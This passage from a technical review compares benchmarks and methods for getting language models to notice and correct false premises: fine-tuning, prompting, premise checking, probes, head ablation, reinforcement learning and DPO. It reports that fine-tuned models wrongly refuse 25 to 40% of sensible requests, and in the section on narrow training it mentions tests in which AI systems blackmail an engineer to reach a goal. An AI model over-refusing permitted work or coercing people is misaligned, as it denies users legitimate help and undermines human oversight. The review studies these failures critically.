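| Copies the label of the most similar training question | 54.1 |
| Trained on the question alone | 66.9 |
| Trained on the question and passages from Wikipedia | 66.3 |
| The same, with extra questions labelled by a program | 67.1 |
| Trained on the question and the top Reddit comment | 75.6 |
| People with web search | 70.9 |
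| People with the top Reddit comment | 85.1 |

The Wikipedia passages didn't help. Yu and colleagues found that the search had failed to find good enough evidence for 86% of the false premises that the Wikipedia-based detector missed. A detector that does equally well without evidence may be relying more on topic and phrasing than on facts.

The comparison with people makes the detectors look worse than they are. The labels came from the top comment, so anyone who saw it had a large advantage. People who had to search the web beat the best Wikipedia-based detector by less than 4 points, and they answered only 186 questions, so chance could explain the difference. Of the 44 mistakes that Yu and colleagues examined, 43% came from real disagreement about what the user had assumed or whether it needed correcting, and another 11% came from labeling errors, so no detector could score close to 100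 against these labels.

Writing a correction was harder than detecting the problem. On a scale from 0 to 3, human raters gave corrections from the models that used Wikipedia an average of 0.6, compared with 2.7 for corrections written by annotators. In about half of the cases, the "false premise" a model identified was true.

These scores alone hardly show that natural false premises are harder to detect than invented ones. They look much worse than the 86.6% accuracy that Hu and colleagues reached on invented questions, but the measures and model sizes differ. Hu and colleagues' best detector had 11 billion parameters, while the CREPE detectors used RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million. On the invented questions, OPT-350M, which is nearly the same size as RoBERTa-large, reached 65.1%, and T5-Large, which is about twice as big, reached 75.4%.

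Human performance is better evidence. Hu and colleagues expect an average person to classify nearly all of their FalseQA questions correctly, though they didn't test this. People who could search the web scored only 70.9 on CREPE. The two datasets also contain different kinds of mistakes. In a sample of 50 false premises from CREPE, 22% concerned a relationship between facts, usually a cause, while false causes make up 5.6% of FalseQA. Training on FalseQA therefore gives a model few examples of one of the most common mistakes Reddit users make.

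Training on real questions is no guarantee either, since fine-tuning on CREPE made Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse at correcting CREPE's own false premises.

### A falsehood hidden in one step of several

One of the 700 questions in *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) is which Iranian wrestler won the 125 kg freestyle title at the Olympics where Zahra Nemati first carried Iran's flag. To catch the mistake, a model has to work out that Nemati carried the flag in Rio in 2016, and then know that no Iranian won the 125 kg class there, although Hassan Yazdani won gold in the 74 kg class. Each question offers three plausible answers and "I do not know", which counts as correct. Models that chose it then had to indicate whether they lacked the knowledge or thought the question contained false information.

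| Model | Chose "I do not know" | Score for identifying false information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 46% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 29% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 5% | 6% |

The last column can't be a share of all questions, because models could give a reason only after choosing "I do not know", and GPT-4o and DeepSeek score higher there than in the first column. If it is a share of the "I do not know" replies, GPT-4o noticed the false premise in about 6% of all questions (0.23 × 0.25), and even Claude did so in only 11%.

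The multiple-choice format probably makes the models look worse than they are, since none of the four options is "the question is wrong". But the four models Shafiei and colleagues tested still scored only 18 to 46% when asked for a free answer with an explanation. These models are from February 2025 and had no special training, so newer ones may do much better.

It's also unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the extra step. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts correctly 80% of the time. If these are independent, it recalls both only 64% of the time, so it would miss more false premises even if it always checked for them. Shafiei and colleagues didn't include one-step versions of their questions, such as who won the 125 kg class in 2016, or clean versions, though both would be simple to add. A clean version of the wrestling question would ask about the 74 kg class, and a model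 that also objected to that version would just be objecting to complicated questions.

### From drug names to singers and places

The most favourable evidence for transfer comes from a medical experiment. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to write letters warning people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and telling them to take the generic instead. The two names refer to the same drug, so the letters would make no sense. Although an earlier study had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 wrote all 50 letters.

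The training set contained only 300 examples. Chen and colleagues took 50 drugs, wrote a request in each direction (brand to generic and generic to brand), and collected a good refusal to each request from each of three OpenAI models. To get these refusals, they added a reminder to recall what the names mean and permission to refuse. They removed both additions from the training examples so that the smaller models would learn to respond this way without them. Training Llama3-8B took less than an hour and cost under $10.

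They tested the result on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set:

| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Refused with the right reason, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 100% | 5% | 79% |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 99% | 0% | 70% |

Chen and colleagues report similar improvements for singers, writers with pen names, and places with two names, which is impressive transfer from fine-tuning on questions about 50 drugs. The model's explanations matter more than its refusals, because a model can refuse out of habit but can't explain that two names belong to the same writer without recalling that fact.

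The questions on every subject in the test make the same kind of mistake, treating two names for one thing as names for two things. The experiment shows that a habit of correcting such questions can transfer from drugs to singers. It does not show that the habit transfers to other kinds of mistake, such as wrong dates or causes. The models also clearly had the facts they needed, which makes this an ideal case for fine-tuning.

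The training set had no sensible requests, so the fine-tuned models might refuse those too. Chen and colleagues tested 20 sensible requests, including letters about real drug recalls. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12, giving false-alarm rates of 25% and 40%. The models explained each refusal, but the user still didn't get a letter. With so few requests, the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, at 11 to 47% and 22 to 61%, but even the lower ends are high. These results suggest that the models became too quick to refuse, although Chen and colleagues conclude that they did not. If 13% of requests were illogical and a model refused all of these plus 25% of the rest, only 37% of its refusals would be justified.

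Scores on ten general tests, including medical licensing exams, barely changed. But those tests consist mostly of ordinary questions, and the model's refusals occur on requests that resemble the training examples. A few hundred sensible requests in the same format, such as asking for a letter that recommends one of two genuinely different drugs, would have been a better addition to the training set and a better test of the finished model.

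### False theorems

Fine-tuning did much less for mathematics. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) collected 504 problems from 2025 competitions and had a language model turn each one into a plausible but false theorem. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked and improved the theorems. When told to prove them, Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, tried to 55.6% of the time, and GPT-5, the best model tested, tried to 29.0% of the time.

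To train Qwen3-4B, Petrov and colleagues took about 15,000 other problems and made half of them false in the same way, but without the expert check. They collected more than 30,000 of the model's own replies and kept those that either disproved a false theorem and recovered the true one or made a genuine attempt to solve a sound problem. From the remaining 13,000 examples, they drew a training set with 90% false theorems and 10% sound problems.

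| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to prove the false theorem | 55.6% | 51.0% |
| Solved the original problem | 33.4% | 37.9% |

The first improvement is about 23 of 504 theorems, which may be partly luck. The second is reassuring, because a model that had learned to reject everything would have solved fewer of the original problems. The training and test theorems came from the same procedure, so a change of subject or style can't explain why the gain was so small.

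A likelier explanation is that the model often couldn't tell that the theorem was false. Among the problems that called for a proof, Qwen3-4B accepted 67.0% of the false theorems when it had failed to solve the original problem. It still accepted 43.8% when it had solved the original, so ability is only part of the explanation. Having the model check and revise its own proof several times, without any training, cut the overall rate of accepting false theorems from 55.6% to 43.1%, a larger drop than fine-tuning produced. The model has to work out whether each new theorem is false, whereas it already knows the single fact it needs to recognise that two drug names match.

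Petrov and colleagues also made it look as if the model itself had proposed the false theorem earlier in the conversation, and the share of false theorems it tried to prove rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. They ran this test on untrained models, and it isn't quite the same as a user insisting. Still, this result and the weaker results that Sathyanathan and colleagues got with more forceful wording show that a test with one bare question per conversation can underestimate the problem.

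### Training on cases like the test

Similar trouble appears when companies train models to stop other bad behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which an AI system can reach its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer. These tests don't involve false premises, so the results are evidence only about narrow training in general.

Kutasov and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 made-up scenarios that closely resembled the tests and in which the model always behaved well. This lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training replies also explained the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios like the tests did not improve the results of separate audits, which covered a much wider range of situations.

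A very different training set, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the model gave thoughtful advice, worked better. A model trained on about 3 million tokens of these conversations did about as well on the original tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it did better on the audits. The equivalent for misleading questions might be to have the model help a user find hidden assumptions in a survey or a list of interview questions. The model would then practice looking for premises in a setting where nobody is trying to mislead it. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

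Kutasov and colleagues add that training directly on the cases that matter is sensible for some narrow problems. It could suit a pharmacy chatbot that mainly needs to recognise duplicate drug names. It does not suit a general chatbot, because nobody can list every false assumption its users will make.

### Holding out whole types of question

A random split puts the same kinds of question in the training and test sets. To measure transfer, the trainer should instead keep a whole category out of training, including its clean questions:

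| Keep out of training | How to test it |
| --- | --- |
| An error type | Train on seven of FalseQA's eight types and test on the eighth, such as false causes |
| A subject | Leave out everything about medicine, then test on medical questions with the same types of error |
| A source | Train on invented questions and test on questions from real users |
| Questions with several steps | Train on one-step questions, then test on one-step and two-step versions of new facts |
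| Forceful wording | Train on neutral questions, then put new premises into Sathyanathan and colleagues' five wordings |

The first test is easy to run because FalseQA's annotators recorded the error type of every question. Hu and colleagues split their data at random, so they trained their detectors on all eight types.

A score on a new type means little by itself, since some types are harder than others. The trainer therefore needs two comparisons, the untrained model and a model that did train on that type, with the same total number of pairs. If their accuracies are *A*₀ and *A*ᵢₙ, and the model that never saw the type scores *A*ₒᵤₜ, the share of the gain that transfers is

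$$T=\frac{A_{\text{out}}-A_0}{A_{\text{in}}-A_0}$$

Suppose the untrained model gets 54% of the questions about false causes right, the model trained on such questions gets 87%, and the model trained without them gets 72%. Then *T* = 18/33, or 0.55, so a little over half of the gain comes from something more general than practice with false causes. All three models must answer the same test questions, none of which can appear in any model's training data.

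Small categories make accuracy estimates less precise. FalseQA's rarest type, a position beyond the end of a list, makes up 4.6% of 2,365 pairs, or about 109 pairs (218 questions). Even if all 218 questions go into the test, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 3 points. If half of them go into training for the comparison model, the standard error rises to about 4 points. It makes sense to start with the larger types and repeat each run several times.

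Three precautions make the results easier to interpret:

1. **Check the facts first.** Run the knowledge check on the held-out questions too, and report the results separately for facts the untrained model knows. Otherwise, missing knowledge will look like a failure to transfer.
2. **Include clean questions of the same kind.** Without them, a habit of objecting to anything unfamiliar would look like perfect transfer.
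3. **Lock one source away.** If the trainer keeps adjusting the training data to improve a held-out score, that test stops measuring transfer. At least one set of real users' questions should stay unused until the training recipe is final.

The pattern of failures then shows what to add. If the model does well on new subjects but not on new types of error, more subjects won't help much, and the next hundred pairs should contain new types of error. If it does well on both but fails on real users' questions, the trainer should collect some of those and write clean partners for them. If it fails only where it also gets the direct questions wrong, the pairs are probably not the problem.

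## Prompts, fact-checking, probes and reinforcement learning compared

Paired fine-tuning needs a few hundred labelled pairs, access to the model's weights, and a model that already knows most of the relevant facts. A developer who lacks one of these can instead prompt the model to look for errors, check each premise before answering, use a small classifier to pick out suspicious questions, switch off parts of the network, or reward good replies rather than write them. Several of these methods also combine well with fine-tuning.

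### Telling the model to look for errors

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes the least work. Self-Dual-Critique, one of the prompts that Wang and colleagues tested, instructs the model to first check the question for factual errors, point out any it finds, and otherwise answer normally. It adds a few dozen words to each request and requires no training.

A developer with some labelled questions can let a program improve the prompt. GEPA, a prompt optimiser, starts from a simple prompt, has a language model read graded answers and suggest changes, and keeps the versions that score best. Wang and colleagues capped it at 500 evaluation calls but still found it too expensive to run on more than two of their five models.

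Gemini 3 Flash responded to these prompts as follows on Cancer-Myth, without any documents to consult. The figures are the percentages of replies that scored 4 or 5 out of 5:

| Prompt | False-premise questions | Ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just answer | 29 | 100 |
| Look for errors, then answer | 54 | 73 |
| Decide whether there is a false premise, then answer | 92 | 5 |
| Optimised on false-premise questions only | 97 | 25 |
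| Optimised on both kinds of question | 50 | 97 |

The prompt that did best on false premises made the model challenge or doubt most ordinary questions. The prompt optimised on both false-premise and ordinary questions is far more usable. If 13% of questions have false premises, its weighted average score is 4.65, about the same as the 4.63 for simply answering, so the extra corrections barely change the overall score. Prompt optimisation should include ordinary questions for the same reason that a training set needs clean partners for its misleading questions.

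How well a prompt works depends heavily on the model and the questions. The instruction to look for errors raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of good corrections on Cancer-Myth only from 1% to 7%, and it lowered Gemini's rate on the Reddit questions in CREPE from 71% to 59%.

*ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) cites Hu and colleagues' experiments as evidence that fine-tuning works better than putting examples in the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning. Those experiments used much older models, which were worse at following instructions. With a current model, it makes sense to try a good prompt before building any training pairs, and to use its results as the baseline for fine-tuning.

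### Checking each premise

Wang and Blanco (2025), in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, break a question into atomic assumptions, each a single claim, and check them separately. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" would go through these steps:

1. The model turns the question into a statement, such as "Mark Zuckerberg started Google in a certain year."
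2. It lists the assumptions: Google has a founder, and Zuckerberg is that founder.
3. A search supplies relevant passages. If there are none, the model writes down what it knows.
4. The model, or a separate checker, labels each assumption true or false.
5. The model writes a reply, with instructions to correct any assumption labelled false.

Wang and Blanco tested five models and found that retrieved evidence helped and checking atomic assumptions helped more. The method also identifies which assumption failed, which makes mistakes easier to trace. Its main drawback is that it is slow. With two assumptions and no documents, the steps above take six calls to the model instead of one, and most must wait for the previous call to finish.

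On Cancer-Myth, this pipeline raised Gemini's rate of good corrections from 29% to 84%, but lowered its rate of good replies to ordinary questions from 100% to 58%. Wang and colleagues say the fourth step causes such losses because weak checkers reject many true premises.

A fact-checker that can answer only "true" or "false" can't report that it is unsure, so it tends to label premises it can't confirm as false. Giving it documents doesn't necessarily help, since they may cover the right subject without mentioning the premise. Peng and colleagues built a dataset of questions that a relevant-looking news article doesn't answer. One asks how a football player's catching ability influenced a team's decision to draft him, but the article never discusses the decision.

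The errors also accumulate, as they do in three-stage fine-tuning, because a question usually rests on several premises and wrongly rejecting even one spoils the reply.

Specialised models and longer reasoning didn't solve the problem. A medical version of Llama accepted only 31% of the true premises in the cancer questions. Gemini was given four passages to consult when judging premises built from Wikidata, and its acceptance of true ones fell from 68% to 53% when it reasoned first. Web search worked better on these premises, with Gemini accepting 76% of the true ones and rejecting 94% of the false ones.

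A third verdict, "not found", would probably help too. The system would then challenge a premise only if the evidence contradicted it. If it found no evidence either way, it would answer the question and mention that it couldn't confirm the premise. Wang and colleagues' checkers didn't have this option, so its benefit is untested here.

### Using a probe to choose which questions to check

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, like the ones that Wagner trained to recognise false premises. The probe in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* takes the hidden state *h* at the end of the prompt and calculates the probability that the question is sound:

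$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and leaves the language model unchanged. This takes very little computing power, but it requires several hundred labelled questions and the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide.

An even simpler probe worked slightly better. Its *w* is the difference between the average hidden state of the sound questions and that of the false-premise questions. Across five models, its AUROC on Reddit questions was 0.74 to 0.78, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for the trained classifier.

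In a pilot published in July 2026, Wagner used the trained probe to decide which questions Llama-3.1-8B should challenge. The test had 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from CREPE, none of which the probe had trained on. Questions that looked suspicious went to a prompt that told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering, and the rest went to an ordinary prompt. He then repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of each kind of question that the models challenged:

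| Policy | Llama: false premise | Llama: sound | Qwen: false premise | Qwen: sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never use the challenge prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always use it | 74 | 57 | 76 | 78 |
| Use it on a random 35% of questions | 26 | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| Use it on the 35% that the probe finds most suspicious | 42 | 14 | 41 | 16 |

When Llama always used the challenge prompt, it "corrected" true premises with false statements, including that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen challenged sound questions slightly more often than faulty ones. The prompt made both models object more often but did not make them better at telling faulty questions from sound ones.

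The probe supplied some of that judgement but missed more false premises. The share of Llama's challenges aimed at a false premise rose only from 56% to 75%, although Wagner describes the improvement as roughly a tripling of precision. If 13% of questions had false premises, the share would rise from 16% to 31%, and more than two thirds of the challenges would still be aimed at sound questions. The test is also small enough that the difference between 14% and 20% for Llama could be due to chance, although Qwen's results differ in the same direction.

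A justified challenge can still contain a wrong correction. When Llama always used the prompt, Wagner's automatic comparison with CREPE's reference corrections confirmed only 53% of its explicit challenges to false premises. If that share also holds for the questions the probe selects, about 22% of false-premise questions would receive a confirmed correction (0.42 × 0.53). The true figure may be higher, because the comparison misses some correct answers that are worded differently from the references.

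A probe can also learn differences in wording instead of whether a question is answerable. On SelfAware, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, Wagner's probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier using only the words in each question reached 0.87, since the two kinds of question came from different sources. The probes did much worse on CREPE, whose sound and false-premise questions come from the same forum. Four of the models could accept only 9 to 25% of the sound questions with confidence that no more than 15% of the false-premise ones would get through.

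### Switching off attention heads

Yuan and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama-2 that make it go along with a false premise. They tested its attention heads one at a time, and a model of this size has more than a thousand. To measure how much one head contributes to the error, they ran the model three times:

1. They gave it a question with a wrong year, followed by a sentence for it to complete with the right year, and recorded its score for the right answer.
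2. They replaced the wrong year with "XX" and stored the output of every head.
3. They ran the original question again, but gave one head its stored output from the "XX" run and held the other heads at their values from the first run.

If the score for the right year rose in the third run, that head had been passing on the influence of the wrong one. Yuan and colleagues collected the heads that did this most often and set their output to zero at the position of the false words. They switched off 5 heads in the 7-billion-parameter model and 15 or 20 in the 13-billion-parameter model, or roughly 0.5 to 1.25% of the total. The percentages of answers that contained the right fact were:

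| Model and questions | Original | Heads switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b, films | 46.5 | 77.7 |
| Llama-2-7b, prizes | 14.4 | 38.6 |
| Llama-2-13b, films | 24.3 | 59.0 |
| Llama-2-13b, prizes | 4.8 | 24.3 |

The paper's headline gain of nearly 20 points is the smallest of the four. Switching off random heads had almost no effect on the film questions, which suggests that the chosen heads matter. In the smaller model, heads found using prize questions worked just as well on film questions. In the larger model, results on film questions ranged from 38% to 63%, depending on the wording of the prize question used to find the heads.

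This is difficult in practice because the system needs the location of the false words. Yuan and colleagues had it because they had inserted the wrong years themselves. For a real user's question, another system would first have to find the mistake, and it could simply pass that information to the model.

Wang and colleagues' 2026 retest on other models found little benefit. Good corrections by Qwen2.5-7B rose from 24% to 27% on CREPE and fell from 1% to 0% on Cancer-Myth. On questions built from Wikidata, Llama-3-8B gained 4 points on false premises but lost 13 on ordinary questions. However, the retest reused the positions of the heads in Llama-2 instead of finding the relevant heads in each new model. Heads in the same position need not have the same function in separately trained models, so the result shows that the positions don't carry over, but not whether the method would work with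 a new search.

### Rewarding replies instead of writing them

Where supervised fine-tuning imitates target answers, reinforcement learning has the model write its own replies, scores each one, and makes high-scoring replies more likely. It tries to maximise the average reward

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

where *y* is a reply that the model with weights *θ* writes to question *q*, and *R*(*y*) is its score. Any wording that corrects the mistake can earn the reward, and a reply that accepts the false premise can lose points. Fine-tuning on good answers never shows the model a bad one.

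Reinforcement learning is flexible, but the model has to write many replies during training, and a grader has to score them all. If the model almost never produces a good reply, there is little to reward, so trainers often begin with a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, applied reinforcement learning to maths and logic problems that lack a necessary piece of information. Their method, ACA-RL, gives five kinds of reply different rewards. Suppose a problem states that a car drove for three hours and asks how far it went, without giving its speed:

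| Kind of reply | Example | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for the missing fact | How fast was the car going? | 1.0 |
| Gives a conditional answer | Three times its speed per hour | 0.6 |
| Abstains | The problem doesn't give enough information | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | If it drove at 60 km/h, 180 km | −0.3 |
| Invents the fact silently | 180 km | −1.0 |

They generated 120,000 such problems by removing or blurring a condition that the solution needs, and mixed them with complete problems so that about 30% of the training questions had a gap. The test had 274 problems checked by people. Its score averages the points for each kind of reply, so it isn't the percentage of problems that the model handled correctly. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

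| Training | Missing-premise score | Accuracy on ordinary school maths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised start only | 22.81 | 83.7% |
| Reward for right answers only | 8.66 | 93.9% |
| Reward for right answers and "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.0% |
| ACA-RL | 51.73 | 91.5% |

Rewarding only right answers made the model better at maths but much worse at noticing missing information, probably because every training problem had an answer and admitting doubt was never rewarded. A prompt that asked for expressions of uncertainty scored just 9.58.

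ACA-RL's lead over the "I don't know" reward is much less convincing. It is 3 points here, 2 for Llama-3.1-8B and 8 for Qwen3-14B, and the test uses the same categories as ACA-RL's reward. On simple abstention, the "I don't know" version did better, scoring 95% against 91% on one outside set of unanswerable problems and 91% against 85% on another. ACA-RL has a clearer advantage in ordinary maths, where it kept more of the model's ability.

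In shorter runs, raising the share of incomplete problems from 30% to 50% increased the missing-premise score from 43.8 to 53.2 but cut accuracy on ordinary school maths from 90.1% to 82.1%.

Missing and false premises differ in how a model can detect them and how it should reply. A model can tell that a problem leaves out a speed just by reading it, but it needs outside knowledge to reject the idea that Zuckerberg started Google. Asking the user for the missing speed is helpful, but asking who founded Google is not. For false premises, the highest reward should go to a reply that corrects the premise accurately and answers what the user meant. The grader would need a reference correction, or it might reward objections that merely sound confident. It would also need to penalize objections to questions with nothing wrong in them.

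### Noticing a problem and still answering

Reasoning models sometimes write that a problem lacks information and then answer it anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having a language model read both the reasoning and the final answer. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote that information was missing in 45.3% of incomplete problems but abstained on only 18.6%.

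The Judge-Then-Solve method makes the model decide whether it can answer a question before it starts solving it. If it decides it can't, it has to stop there. The models were first fine-tuned on 1,091 examples of this format. Reinforcement learning then rewarded a valid format, a final answer consistent with the model's initial judgment, and the right outcome. A small additional reward discouraged long reasoning when the model should have abstained but didn't.

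| Method | DeepSeek: noticed | DeepSeek: abstained | Qwen3-30B: noticed | Qwen3-30B: abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Prompt to check for missing information | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without the format | 64.7% | 52.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

Without any training, the prompt did as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on DeepSeek and slightly better on Qwen. On Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve detected no more gaps than the prompt did, and its improvement came from acting on the gaps it detected. Paired fine-tuning has a similar aim.

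The training used eight high-end graphics processors and about 19,000 replies for DeepSeek and 26,000 for Qwen. It also made the models refuse some problems that they could have solved. On complete problems, DeepSeek's answer rate fell from 100% to 92.4% and its accuracy from 91.8% to 86.8%. Qwen's answer rate fell from 100% to 94.7% and its accuracy from 97.5% to 93.4%. Gu and colleagues consider this acceptable where unsupported answers are dangerous. But if most users supply enough information, wrongly refusing 5 to 8% of them is a substantial drawback.

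### Learning from a good and a bad reply

Preference training is a cheaper middle way. Each example has a question, a good reply and a bad one, and the model learns to favour the good reply. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the usual version, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here Δ is the log-probability of the good reply minus that of the bad one, first for the model in training and then for a frozen copy of the original. The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in Δ. At the start, the two differences are equal and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. With *β* = 0.1, raising the trained model's Δ by 10 lowers the loss to 0.31. Training doesn't require generating new replies, and the comparison with the original discourages large changes to the model.

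Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FINER*, used DPO on true and false questions about images. For a picture of a cat and a door frame, a false question might ask whether the viewer can see a cat and a pillar. The good reply rejects the pillar and names what is there, and the bad reply accepts the pillar. True questions also have a good and a bad reply, so the training doesn't favor objecting to every question.

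They also ran supervised fine-tuning on the good replies alone, which makes this an unusually direct comparison of the two methods. A model got a point only if it chose the right option for both the true and the false version of a question. InternVL-3.5-8B scored as follows:

| What the question is about | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several objects | 74.2% | 37.5% | 76.5% |
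| Several attributes of an object | 71.9% | 49.5% | 78.3% |
| Several relations | 49.8% | 55.2% | 64.1% |
| A "what" question with a wrong attribute | 25.5% | 18.9% | 36.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on three of the four types, even though the training data included both versions. It also lowered the score on a general test of image understanding from 68.0% to 63.3%, while DPO left it at 68.3%. The supervised model may have learned the templates of the good replies so closely that it did badly on a multiple-choice test, and a poorly chosen learning rate could have had a similar effect. Still, the result is a good reason to try DPO when supervised fine-tuning on pairs damages other abilities.

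Only the "what" questions take something false for granted, since the others ask directly whether the false part is there. DPO helped with the "what" questions, but a larger model helped more. The 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL-3.5 scored 50.9% without DPO.

The same method could work for text. The bad reply to a misleading question would be an answer that accepts its premise, and the bad reply to the matching question without that premise would be an unnecessary correction. A trainer who already has such pairs of questions could collect both kinds of bad reply from the model's mistakes.

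### Choosing a method

The table assumes the developer has already tested a simple prompt. Most of the combinations in the last column are reasonable extensions of the evidence, not methods tested on misleading questions.

| Situation | Main method | What to combine it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer can't change the model or see its hidden states | A prompt optimised on both misleading and ordinary questions | Web search for questions about facts |
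| The model knows the facts but accepts false premises | Paired fine-tuning | The best prompt, both while collecting target answers and as a baseline |
| The facts are recent, obscure or specialised | Search and premise checking, with a "not found" verdict | Fine-tuning on passages that support, contradict or don't mention the premise |
| The weights are available, but there is no budget for training | A probe that selects questions for checking | A search-based check of the selected questions, since the model's own corrections are often wrong |
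| Fine-tuning on pairs causes false alarms or damages other abilities | DPO on the same pairs | Bad replies taken from the fine-tuned model, including needless corrections |
| The model notices problems in its reasoning but answers anyway | A verdict before the answer, with rewards for acting on it | A short round of supervised fine-tuning to teach the format |
| Users leave out necessary information | Reinforcement learning that rewards asking or giving a conditional answer | Complete problems in the same training run, and false-premise pairs if users also make factual mistakes |
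| A missed false premise could cause serious harm | Premise checking on every question, with reliable sources | Paired fine-tuning, and a person to review doubtful cases |
| The aim is to understand why a model accepts false premises | Switching off attention heads | A new search for the relevant heads in each model, including after fine-tuning |
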